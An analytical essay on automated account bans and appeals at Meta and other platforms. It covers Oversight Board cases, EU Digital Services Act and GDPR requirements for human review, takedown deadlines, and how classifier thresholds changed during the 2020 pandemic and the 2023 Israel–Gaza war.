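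Account bans are the hardest case because users can lose so much. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that small-business owners can lose their livelihood and other users their photos and past messages. McConnell puts the number of accounts Meta disables at billions a year. Most of these are presumably fakes that spammers created in bulk. But if Meta disabled two billion accounts a year and only one in 10,000 belonged to a real user who had done nothing wrong, 200,000 people a year would lose their accounts by mistake.

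### When software decides both the ban and the appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, using Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified Hanson that it had flagged the accounts for deletion because they broke its rules on fraud and deception, as Constantin recounts from the *New York Times*' reporting. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

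If a notice contains only the name of the rule, "Fraud and deception", the user doesn't know which post, advertisement or login the software flagged, and can only deny fraud in general. Identifying the post would be more useful, because the user could then check whether it exists, who posted it and what it showed.

Users most need a chance to give their side when the decisive fact isn't in the post. Athenia Rodney has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over. The software may have identified the material correctly and been wrong only about who posted it, an error nobody could have corrected by looking at the same pictures again.

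An appeal can correct a mistake only if something changes the second time, such as the evidence, the decision-maker or the standard. Running the same model on the same post again changes nothing, but an automated appeal could use a different model that reads the user's explanation and checks the login records. That might restore a hacked account in minutes, while Hanson waited a week for a refusal. But thieves can also write convincing explanations. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

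Rodney struggled to reach anyone who could reverse the ban. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened. Few banned users can count on a newspaper's help. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

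A company may restore an account without fixing the cause of the mistake. Meta reinstated one influencer, banned him again days later over copyright, then reinstated him a second time. Meta said older tools made the bans the newspaper asked about, but outsiders can't check that explanation. Levi Beers, a commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, asked Meta to keep records of what triggered each ban, whether a model or a rule was responsible, and whether a person reviewed it. Without such records, Meta itself might be unable to trace a mistake to its source.

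### What Meta promises

In its description of the new enforcement system, Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In a March 2026 announcement, it wrote only that people would "continue to play a key role" in its highest-risk decisions, such as these appeals and reports to law enforcement. Someone could play a key role by designing the appeal system or checking a sample of its decisions, without reading a given user's appeal.

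The word "final" is ambiguous too. It could mean that every appeal ends with a person, or that a person decides only the few that get past an automated first stage. Hanson's case is hard to reconcile with the first meaning, because Constantin describes the rejection as automated and Meta told her that no further review was possible. If a person did read her appeal, human review failed to correct the mistake. Meta could remove the doubt by telling users whether a person or an automated system decided their appeal.

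### The Oversight Board's decision

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban. According to the Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), in 2025 Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that the posts were credible threats and justified a permanent ban, although the account did not quite have enough strikes for Meta to disable it automatically.

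Meta's own experts, not software, banned the account after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The first time she complained, staff removed only a post that insulted her. They dealt with the threats only after she complained again. The Board was "seriously concerned" that Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Rodney complained instead that Meta had removed too much, but she too had tried to find an employee who would listen.

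The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the man who ran the account, because he might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram these restrictions only stop a user from broadcasting live. Many users never do that, so a permanent ban may be the first penalty that affects them. The Board suggested blocking new posts for a set period instead. It also found that one page of Meta's published rules set the threshold for a 30-day posting restriction at five strikes, while another set it at ten.

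Most of the evidence about automation came from the public. The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others couldn't appeal, or had their appeals rejected within moments. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help.

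Like appeals, these comments come from a self-selected group, so they can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake. But a rejection within moments is evidence of a poor appeal process even if the ban was right, because nobody could have read the case in that time. The comment period closed on 3 February, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), so the comments describe appeals made before Meta's March announcements.

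The Board responded with principles for Meta and other platforms. The principles cover all four parts of accountability but leave gaps in each.

| Part of accountability | What the Board proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what happened and why | Prompt notice of the rule, the penalty and the role of automation or any government request; a dashboard that banned users can still open | Whether the notice must identify the offending post |
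| Giving one's side | Space for written reasons, perhaps with tags such as "satire" or "news reporting" | Whether the company must reply to those reasons |
| Reaching someone who can reverse the decision | No rerunning of the same automated process; priority for human review in "edge cases" | Who decides which cases are edge cases |
| Correcting the company | Published numbers of bans by rule, region and language, and of bans that followed government requests | How many bans the company reversed, and how many no person had reviewed |

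If a company sends people only edge cases, meaning appeals where its software's confidence is low, reviewers will never see the software's high-confidence mistakes. An appeal over a harmless picture that the model scored at 0.99, for example, would not reach a person. The company could also consider the user's written reasons, and send the appeal to a person whatever the score if the user plausibly claims that the account was hacked.

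The proposed reporting would show how many people Meta bans but not how often it is wrong. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues are members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety. Their *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* says companies should ideally also publish how often they reverse decisions and what errors their AI systems make.

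They also want a person to review every permanent ban of an established, human-run account *before* it takes effect. The rule has to be limited to these accounts because one spammer can create hundreds of accounts a second. Even at a minute each, reviewing a billion bans would take nearly 17 million hours, or a year's work for almost 9,000 people. Established accounts are a much smaller group, and a company could temporarily restrict a dangerous one while someone reviews it. Discord intended to do something similar, but a bug turned its temporary blocks into bans.

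Meta's Oversight Board wrote in the decision that it was making no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, and that it expected to make some in later cases about accounts. Meta therefore had none to accept or reject, although *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) and Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* both described the Board's proposals as recommendations. Banned users also cannot take their own cases to the Board, which has no general authority over account bans.

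Perez reported that Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban. Meta had promised in a January notice, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to implement whatever the Board decided. Since the Board agreed with the ban, that promise didn't require Meta to change anything. McConnell credits the company with some improvements of its own, including an AI support assistant that makes it easier for users to see why Meta removed a post and to follow an appeal.

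### A ban that began with a human reviewer

Another case, announced by the Board on 2 December 2026, is a useful check on the idea that a person's involvement settles the matter. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture. The picture was a historic photograph of Horia Sima, a leader of Romania's fascist Iron Guard, saluting alongside the country's wartime ruler, Ion Antonescu. The account's name contained a racial slur.

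After two users reported the account, a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rule on dangerous organisations. Meta removed it, recorded a severe strike and permanently disabled the account. Meta later referred the case to the Board, saying it is hard to tell from a profile whether a user intends to break the rules.

The reviewer had to decide whether the picture broke a rule, but the ban also depended on what the account was for. Meta inferred from the profile picture that the account supported and represented the Iron Guard. The slur in the name makes this more plausible, but a history teacher could use the same photograph for a different purpose. The Board's announcement doesn't specify whether a person also chose the ban or it followed automatically from the reviewer's finding. A company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the picture even if software then decided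 the penalty.

People can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In its June decision, the Board warned that the factors Meta's staff consider for the most serious bans, such as "user behavior and recent activity", were so broad that the outcome could depend on the reviewer. It recommended a more detailed framework that still left room for judgement. The Board hasn't yet decided the December case. The user never appealed, so even an excellent appeal system would not have reviewed this ban.

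### Appeals or oversight of the whole system?

Some scholars doubt that better appeals would make platforms much more accountable. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers and academics wrongly imagine moderation as a series of small court cases, each with a rule, a ruling and a right of appeal. Douek contends that the most important decisions come earlier, when a company designs its systems, and that giving individual users more rights leaves those decisions untouched and produces "accountability theatre".

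Facebook's treatment of face masks in early 2020 shows what Douek means. While enforcing a ban on mask advertisements, the company took down posts by volunteers who were making masks. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that Facebook could not get every such decision right. It had to choose between removing some volunteers' posts and letting through more advertisements, possibly for counterfeit masks. A successful appeal restores one volunteer's post without changing Facebook's choice between the two kinds of error.

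Appeals also give a skewed picture of moderation mistakes. Douek cited Oversight Board figures showing that users appealed about 20 times as often over their own removed posts as over other people's posts that stayed up. Facebook was surely not making 20 times as many mistakes in removing posts as in leaving them up. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, adds that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men, and that spammers file huge numbers of groundless ones. Keller suggests that users might get fairer results if platforms spent the money on reviewing random samples of removals instead.

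Auditing a random sample of removals can help restore more posts than appeals alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and 60,000 of those mistakes happen because it misreads one slang word. If 5% of the users wrongly affected appeal and four in five of them win, appeals restore 4,000 posts. An auditor who checks 1,000 random removals would find about 100 mistakes, roughly 60 of them involving the same word. The company could then correct the software, rerun it on everything it had removed and restore all 60,000 posts, including those whose authors never appealed.

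The other 40,000 mistakes in the example have no common cause. The auditor would find about 40 of them, and the rest would stand unless the people affected appealed. The main objection to relying on system-wide oversight is that an audit can establish that 97% of a company's bans were correct without restoring any of the accounts in the remaining 3%.

Facebook came close to testing this in the spring of 2020, when its staff looked for patterns in complaints instead of handling most appeals, and Instagram restored far fewer posts. Douek's proposals are more demanding than that internal emergency measure. They include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits under a government agency, according to *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023). Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft of Douek's article for Jotwell, an online law journal, writes that companies would also employ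 people solely to argue for fair moderation and protect those employees from departments with other priorities.

Klonick agrees that appeals are often inadequate, "coming too late and offering too little", but objects to treating them as an alternative to oversight. If moderation is a system, appeals are part of it, and weakening them would discard protections that campaigners spent years winning. Klonick also argues that earlier scholars had already described moderation as a system, and thinks a government agency with power over online speech could endanger democracy.

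A single case can also expose a fault that an audit would miss. Facebook told one user that no appeal was available because of COVID-19, but later reviewed and restored the post. In its decision, the Oversight Board was concerned that Facebook might have wrongly removed many other posts because it had lost part of its internal guidance. Reviewers auditing a random sample without that guidance would have marked those removals as correct. Douek has since written, in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), that the Board had brought about meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation systems.

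Audits can also end up being just for show. Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that watching factory workers more closely can lead them to hide what they do. Waldman finds Douek's argument compelling but warns that companies may comply only in appearance.

The two sides are closer on account bans than on ordinary posts. Douek objects to long appeals partly because of their cost, and asked in the interview what anyone gains from reconsidering a Facebook post six months later. Usually that is very little, but a business that gets its account back after six months recovers its customers and years of work. For the Hansons, losing the accounts was like having someone close their shop overnight. Keller accepts that very consequential decisions deserve a careful process, and gives the ban on Donald Trump as an example.

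## What does the law require a person to review?

In the European Union, a platform may remove a post or ban an account without prior human review, but it may not leave the user's complaint entirely to software. The United States has no such rule for complaints, and some laws set takedown deadlines that give companies good reason to automate.

The Digital Services Act, Europe's main law on the subject, does not require a person to judge a post before a platform removes it. It defines content moderation as activities "whether automated or not". The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, and it protects users in the EU wherever a platform has its headquarters.

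| Stage | What the Act requires | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a removal or ban | Diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement of published rules | No |
| Notice to the user | Specific reasons, including any use of automation | No |
| Complaint to the platform | A free complaint system and a reasoned decision | Yes |
| Outside dispute settlement | A non-binding decision, normally within 90 days | Yes, the members of an independent body |

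Article 23 of the Act, which covers users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, comes closest to requiring review before a penalty. The platform must warn these users before suspending them, and must assess each case individually, considering the user's intention where identifiable. But the article doesn't specify that a person must make the assessment.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review

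Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied and the ways to contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software detected the content and whether automation played a part in the decision. Bulk commercial spam is exempt. A notice that named only a rule, such as the fraud rule Meta cited to Camille Hanson in Portugal, would not be enough.

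Users then have at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This wording suggests that a person must see each complaint, because software alone decides any complaint that no person sees, however closely staff supervise it. A company might still argue that it complies if an employee oversees a system that rejects thousands of complaints. The EU's 2019 copyright directive is clearer. When users contest a removal under its rules for large video and sharing sites, the decision "shall be subject to human review".

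Platforms could afford the staff to follow even the strict interpretation of the law. Users contested about 165 million decisions in two years. If each took one minute to review, the work would take about 1.4 million hours a year, or about 720 full-time staff across all the platforms. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,600.

Having people review every decision in advance would take far more staff than having them review only complaints. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Reviewing each for one minute would have occupied about 11,000 people. Reviewing only the decisions that users complain about needs perhaps a fifteenth of the staff, but it does nothing for users who never complain.

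Article 21 also lets users have a decision reviewed outside the company. National regulators certify dispute bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and may not link their members' pay to the outcome. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses but acted in good faith owes the platform nothing. The body's decision isn't binding, but platforms must report how often they comply. These bodies have overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed, compared with about 30% for the platforms' own complaint systems.

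In October 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Digital Services Act because users couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A person reviewing such an appeal would have little information that the software didn't have. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) that December, concerned other matters, including the company's paid blue ticks.

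In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X whose account the platform had made harder to find. The court held that X's first explanation was too vague for Article 17. It also found that X had breached Article 12, which entitles users to a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Neither the Commission's findings nor this ruling settled how much of the work on a complaint a person must do.

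### Can data-protection law require a person before a ban?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, might require more human review than the Digital Services Act does. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Digital Services Act leaves this right in place.

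Deleting one comment will rarely affect someone enough for Article 22 to apply, but a permanent ban that closes their business probably will. In a parallel case brought by Mekić, the Amsterdam court applied Article 22 even to a temporary restriction on his account's visibility, in part because he used the account professionally. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company that loses its page can't rely on it.

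A company may automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human review then happens after the ban, as under the Digital Services Act. If none of the three exceptions applies, a person must make the initial decision.

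Token human review doesn't satisfy Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement Uber described in deactivating drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a moderator who approves nearly every ban the classifier suggests may not count as the decision-maker, though that case was not about moderation.

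Platforms are most likely to rely on the contract exception, since every user accepts their terms of service. They would have to show that automated bans are necessary, which is easier for mass-produced fake accounts than for established accounts.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen this test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. It would have given companies more certainty and kept the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it.

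National governments deleted the change in their first compromise draft and left Article 22 as it was, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft restated the right in an explanatory recital, along with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can start only once the European Parliament has also adopted a position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), which it had not yet done in late October (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the governments agree on a final law.

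### Terrorist content

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content has the most direct rule on human checks of automated removal. If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the company running it must take measures against that content. If those measures are technical, the company must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing other material. The regulation doesn't specify whether a person must check each post or whether the check must happen before removal. It bars authorities from requiring companies to use automated tools.

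Under a removal order, by contrast, an authority identifies a particular item and the company has one hour to take it down. The company's own reviewer therefore has little time, and has little to decide because an official has already judged the content.

The regulation also requires companies to keep for six months any terrorist content they remove under these orders and measures, for use in appeals and criminal investigations. This is part of what civil-society groups asked platforms to do in April 2020. The requirement doesn't cover a war video that a company removes voluntarily under its own rules, and six months is short for a war-crimes investigation.

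### In a crisis

The Digital Services Act has two provisions for emergencies. The original proposal contained only the voluntary one, now Article 48. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, negotiators added Article 36, which lets the Commission require action, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the late addition would enable far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression.

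The final version of Article 36 applies only when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission may act only if a board of national regulators recommends doing so. The Commission can then require the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The platforms choose the measures, which must be strictly necessary and proportionate. The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission may extend it by up to three more.

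Under Article 48, platforms can agree crisis protocols in advance. Each protocol should define what triggers it, how platforms will protect freedom of expression and how they will report on their actions once the crisis ends. It must include a procedure for setting an end date and can last no longer than the emergency requires, though there is no fixed limit in months.

These provisions concern threats that platforms may be making worse, so they would not have governed the main decision of March 2020, when Facebook and YouTube turned to automation because their reviewers had gone home. A company could still switch to automation for that reason today without the Commission's permission. But under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess the risks before they introduce any function likely to have a critical effect on matters such as illegal content or freedom of expression. Replacing most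 human review with software would arguably count as such a function.

Neither article suspends the right to complain. A protocol may "adapt the resources" for handling complaints, which could mean slower answers or moving staff from other work. In 2020, Facebook users could register disagreement but mostly couldn't get a second decision. That practice would be hard to defend in the EU now, even during a pandemic.

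### What platforms tell the public

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, without personal data. They must also publish reports with the numbers of complaints and reversals. Under Article 15, these reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms report every six months and must break down the accuracy figures by official language. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template.

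Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the first reports in the new format. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, which make up most moderation.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Automation recorded in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | No decisions marked fully automated |
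| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | No decisions marked fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% partly automated |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | Much less than in its report |
| X | None | 20.9 million | Almost none |

The database therefore can't show how many removals were made without human review. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up about 24% of all 630 million statements, which also cover demotions and suspensions. Meta marked none of its decisions as fully automated, although it describes extensive automation in its reports. Pinterest also reported far more full automation than it recorded in the database. If all of Meta's and Pinterest's decisions were fully automated, such decisions would make up almost 90% of all statements.

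X's entries are the least plausible. It filed about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content, and reported making nearly all of the decisions without automation, usually on the day the content appeared. It filed nothing on 52 days and filed half of its statements more than a month after the decision, although the Act requires them "without undue delay". The study can't establish what caused these discrepancies or which of the two sources is right. Platforms may be counting different things or interpreting "automated" differently.

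The accuracy figures are just as hard to use. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of user content, but 0.15% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking items the software catches. Both can be true if accuracy means the share of all items classified correctly. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos break a rule, and the software catches two of them without wrongly flagging anything. Its recall is 0.2%, but it has classified about 99% of the videos correctly. YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements, so it may have measured recall differently for advertisements and user content.

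Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall, and Instagram reported 97% and 73%. Both precision figures are higher than Meta's published worldwide figures, which combine decisions by software and people. The Act sets no minimum for either measure.

Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave accuracy figures by language. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave them by country, and Pinterest did neither. Even if every platform complied fully, the figures would leave out Arabic, one of the languages in which errors are best documented, because it isn't an official language of any EU country.

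Outsiders also can't check whether people decide complaints. Article 15 requires companies to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took, but not how many complaints a person read. The median could expose the worst cases, such as a company that answers half its complaints within seconds. Independent auditors must check every year whether the largest platforms comply with the Act, including Article 20(6). They could pick rejected complaints at random and ask for evidence of who reviewed each one and what that person saw.

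### Deadlines that favour automation

The Digital Services Act requires a "timely" and "diligent" decision on ordinary reports of illegal content but sets no deadline in hours. Other laws set one. In February 2026, for example, India cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government takedown order from 36 hours to three, and the time they have to act on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

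A platform can meet a 36-hour deadline with one shift of reviewers a day, which takes about two people per language. A two- or three-hour deadline requires someone on duty day and night, which takes about five people per language. Covering India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages would take 110 people, even if one reviewer at a time can handle each queue. Meta could easily afford this, but a small service probably couldn't. India's rules call for human oversight when large platforms use automated tools to find certain banned material, including periodic reviews of the tools' accuracy and fairness. This oversight applies to the system as a whole and doesn't require a person to review each post.

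The US Take It Down Act allows more time. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, which software can do well. Speed matters because victims suffer further harm as an image spreads.

Two days is long enough for a person to review most requests, but the law gives platforms little reason to use human reviewers. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform for leaving up an image it should have removed, but a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability and doesn't have to offer the person who posted it an appeal.

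Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 900 of them valid. If it grants them all automatically, it wrongly removes 100 images and faces no penalty. If it uses reviewers who are right nine times in ten, it wrongly removes only 10 but leaves up 90 that it should have taken down. Each of those 90 is a possible violation by the company and leaves a victim without help. A platform could avoid much of this by removing images at once and having a person review any that the uploader contests, but the Act doesn't require that review.

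American federal law leaves most moderation decisions to the companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects them from most lawsuits over what users post and what the companies remove in good faith. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed, which makes it harder for states to dictate those choices. Copyright law has a procedure for contesting removals, but no general federal law requires a platform to explain a ban or hear an appeal. An American user banned by software can usually insist on a human reviewer only if the company has promised one.

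## Did human review return after the crisis?

In April 2020, a month into the pandemic, EFF asked platforms to commit publicly to "restore and expand human review" as soon as the crisis eased. It credited YouTube with limiting strikes and Twitter with ruling out permanent bans by software alone, but warned that measures companies adopt in a crisis often outlast it.

Reviewers at YouTube and Facebook went back to work within the year, but Facebook seems to have kept much of the automation it had added while they were away. Recalling staff would have met only the first half of EFF's request. The second half, expanding human review, meant going beyond the level of early 2020, but Meta has been cutting the number of people who review posts since 2025.

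### The recall of 2020

YouTube began recalling reviewers in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", as Tubefilter reported. He said YouTube relied on trained people to recheck flagged videos, especially for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. In the previous quarter, YouTube had restored half of the videos whose owners appealed. Leaving the work to software would presumably have been cheaper, so the recall is good evidence that the company thought accuracy had fallen.

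Mohan said that machines were still responsible for most removals after the recall. YouTube had earlier said it had roughly 10,000 reviewers in total. Tubefilter asked how many had gone home and how many were back, but had not received an answer when it published.

Most of Facebook's reviewers were working again by August 2020, and action against self-injury posts on Instagram soon recovered. But Facebook's actions against hate speech stayed at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, so it had apparently kept the wider automation as well. Its appeals are harder to track because, until early 2022, its figures excluded users who could only register disagreement. It is also unclear how far Twitter restored review, because its 2020 promise was about permanent suspensions, not the number of people checking posts.

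### A second emergency

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's reviewers were still at work this time, but the company wasn't sure it had enough of them. It lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza in any language. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying and harassment.

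Over the next nine days, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic, or about 240,000 a day. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) cited the 2.2 million figure and complained that Meta had not given separate totals for the two languages.

The Board did not publish the old and new thresholds for removing posts, but press reports gave the thresholds for a milder measure, hiding hostile comments. Meta normally hid a comment if its software was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the region and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A spokesperson said the threshold was lower for Palestinians because more of their comments broke the rules.

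If the software's percentages were accurate, one in five comments that scored exactly 80% would be harmless, as would three in four that scored 25%. The share of mistakes among the comments that Meta began to hide because of the change would therefore be between 20% and 75%. Meta could defend that if the alternative was a very large number of threats, but it is a heavy burden on people who had written nothing wrong.

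Even an equal threshold could have had unequal effects, because lowering the threshold of a classifier that isn't running removes nothing. Warren's letter also said Meta had admitted internally that it wasn't using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram because the classifier didn't work well enough.

### Two videos

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, describes what happened to one post under the lower thresholds. In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Software removed it as too graphic. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal without human review because the classifier's confidence score was high.

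No person assessed the video until the Board chose the case. Meta then found that it could not tell for certain whether the video showed internal organs, the detail the ban depended on, and restored the video with a warning screen. The Board concluded that too little human oversight of automated moderation in a crisis can lead a company to remove speech of great public interest by mistake.

A human reviewer might also have removed the video. Meta told its reviewers to apply such bans literally, and this one did not let them use a warning screen instead. Human review would have helped determine whether the video showed organs, but it would not have fixed the badly drafted rule. A reviewer who thought organs were visible would have had to remove the video, although the policy's stated purpose was to allow graphic footage that raises awareness of war crimes.

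According to Warren's letter, Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which other users could not contest a restriction on their account because the appeal button did not work, was disabled or led nowhere. In three later cases about posts on the war, the Oversight Board found that an automated tool had closed appeals from people who wanted Meta to remove the posts, without human review. Moderators had looked at some of the earlier reports.

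The second video from that December, the subject of the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. A Facebook user had posted it with a caption urging people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta banned all footage of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, whatever the purpose. It had added this video to a bank of known files, and software removed matching copies, so thresholds had little to do with the removal. The Board agreed that the removal followed Meta's rule at the time.

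But families were sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, so Meta decided to make an exception. Someone now had to judge why each user had posted the video. On about 20 October, Meta began to allow the footage, but only from accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees extra human review to selected users. It set this limit partly because of "uncertain human review capacity". Everyone else, including hostages' relatives outside the programme, had to wait until 16 November, and the exception did not cover anything they had posted before that date. The Board thought this wait of almost four weeks was too long.

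### When do temporary measures end?

Meta had called its lower thresholds temporary, but on 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it still had not returned them to their earlier levels. The Oversight Board accepted that a company may temporarily place tighter limits on speech if they are proportionate. It also approved of Meta not recording a strike when it removed a video for matching a banned one, a safeguard that resembled YouTube's in 2020. The Board pointed out that this protects the account but not the footage, which may be evidence of a crime.

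The Board also noted that the situation had changed by November. In October, attackers had been using social media to broadcast atrocities. The following month, the problem was getting information out of Gaza, because few journalists could enter and internet connections kept failing. That weakened the case for removing doubtful footage well before the war was over. A company that reviews its emergency settings only after a crisis ends will therefore often do so too late.

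The Board set no date for restoring the thresholds. It repeated earlier advice that Meta should announce how long a measure will last and when it expires, but it was discussing exceptions that *allow* banned content, such as the one for hostage videos. It made no formal recommendations about Al-Shifa, so Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) closed the matter with no further updates.

A year later, Meta said it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when, according to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. If the reversal included the thresholds, they stayed low for at least two months and perhaps for more than a year. This is a partial exception to EFF's warning, since the measure did end, but users had no way of knowing when.

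One lasting improvement to human review came out of an earlier round of the same conflict, the fighting of May 2021. The consultancy BSR afterwards advised Meta to send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. In November 2024 Meta introduced a system that does this (Meta, 2025). It addresses the mismatch that Elswah and colleagues found when a Tunisian moderator had to judge posts from the Gulf. Meta expects the system to reduce mistakes but has given no figures. It dropped BSR's proposal to measure how much hateful content attacks particular groups, partly because it lacked resources.

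### Less automation without more people

In January 2025 Meta scaled back much of its automated moderation. Zuckerberg announced that its filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg, as quoted by Kayyali, also said the filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything.

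This was the opposite of what Meta had done in October 2023. Higher thresholds should lead to fewer wrongful removals but leave more violations up, and Meta later reported far fewer mistakes.

Meta would no longer look for bullying, harassment or self-harm on its own initiative. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that this change worried him more than the end of fact-checking, which got most of the attention. User reports are a poor substitute in the case of self-harm, because people who seek out posts that encourage it are unlikely to report them.

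The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers on Facebook tripled after the change, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). The group blamed Meta's new policies. Meta had relaxed its rules on hateful speech at the same time as it cut back its filters, so the increase can't be attributed to reduced filtering alone.

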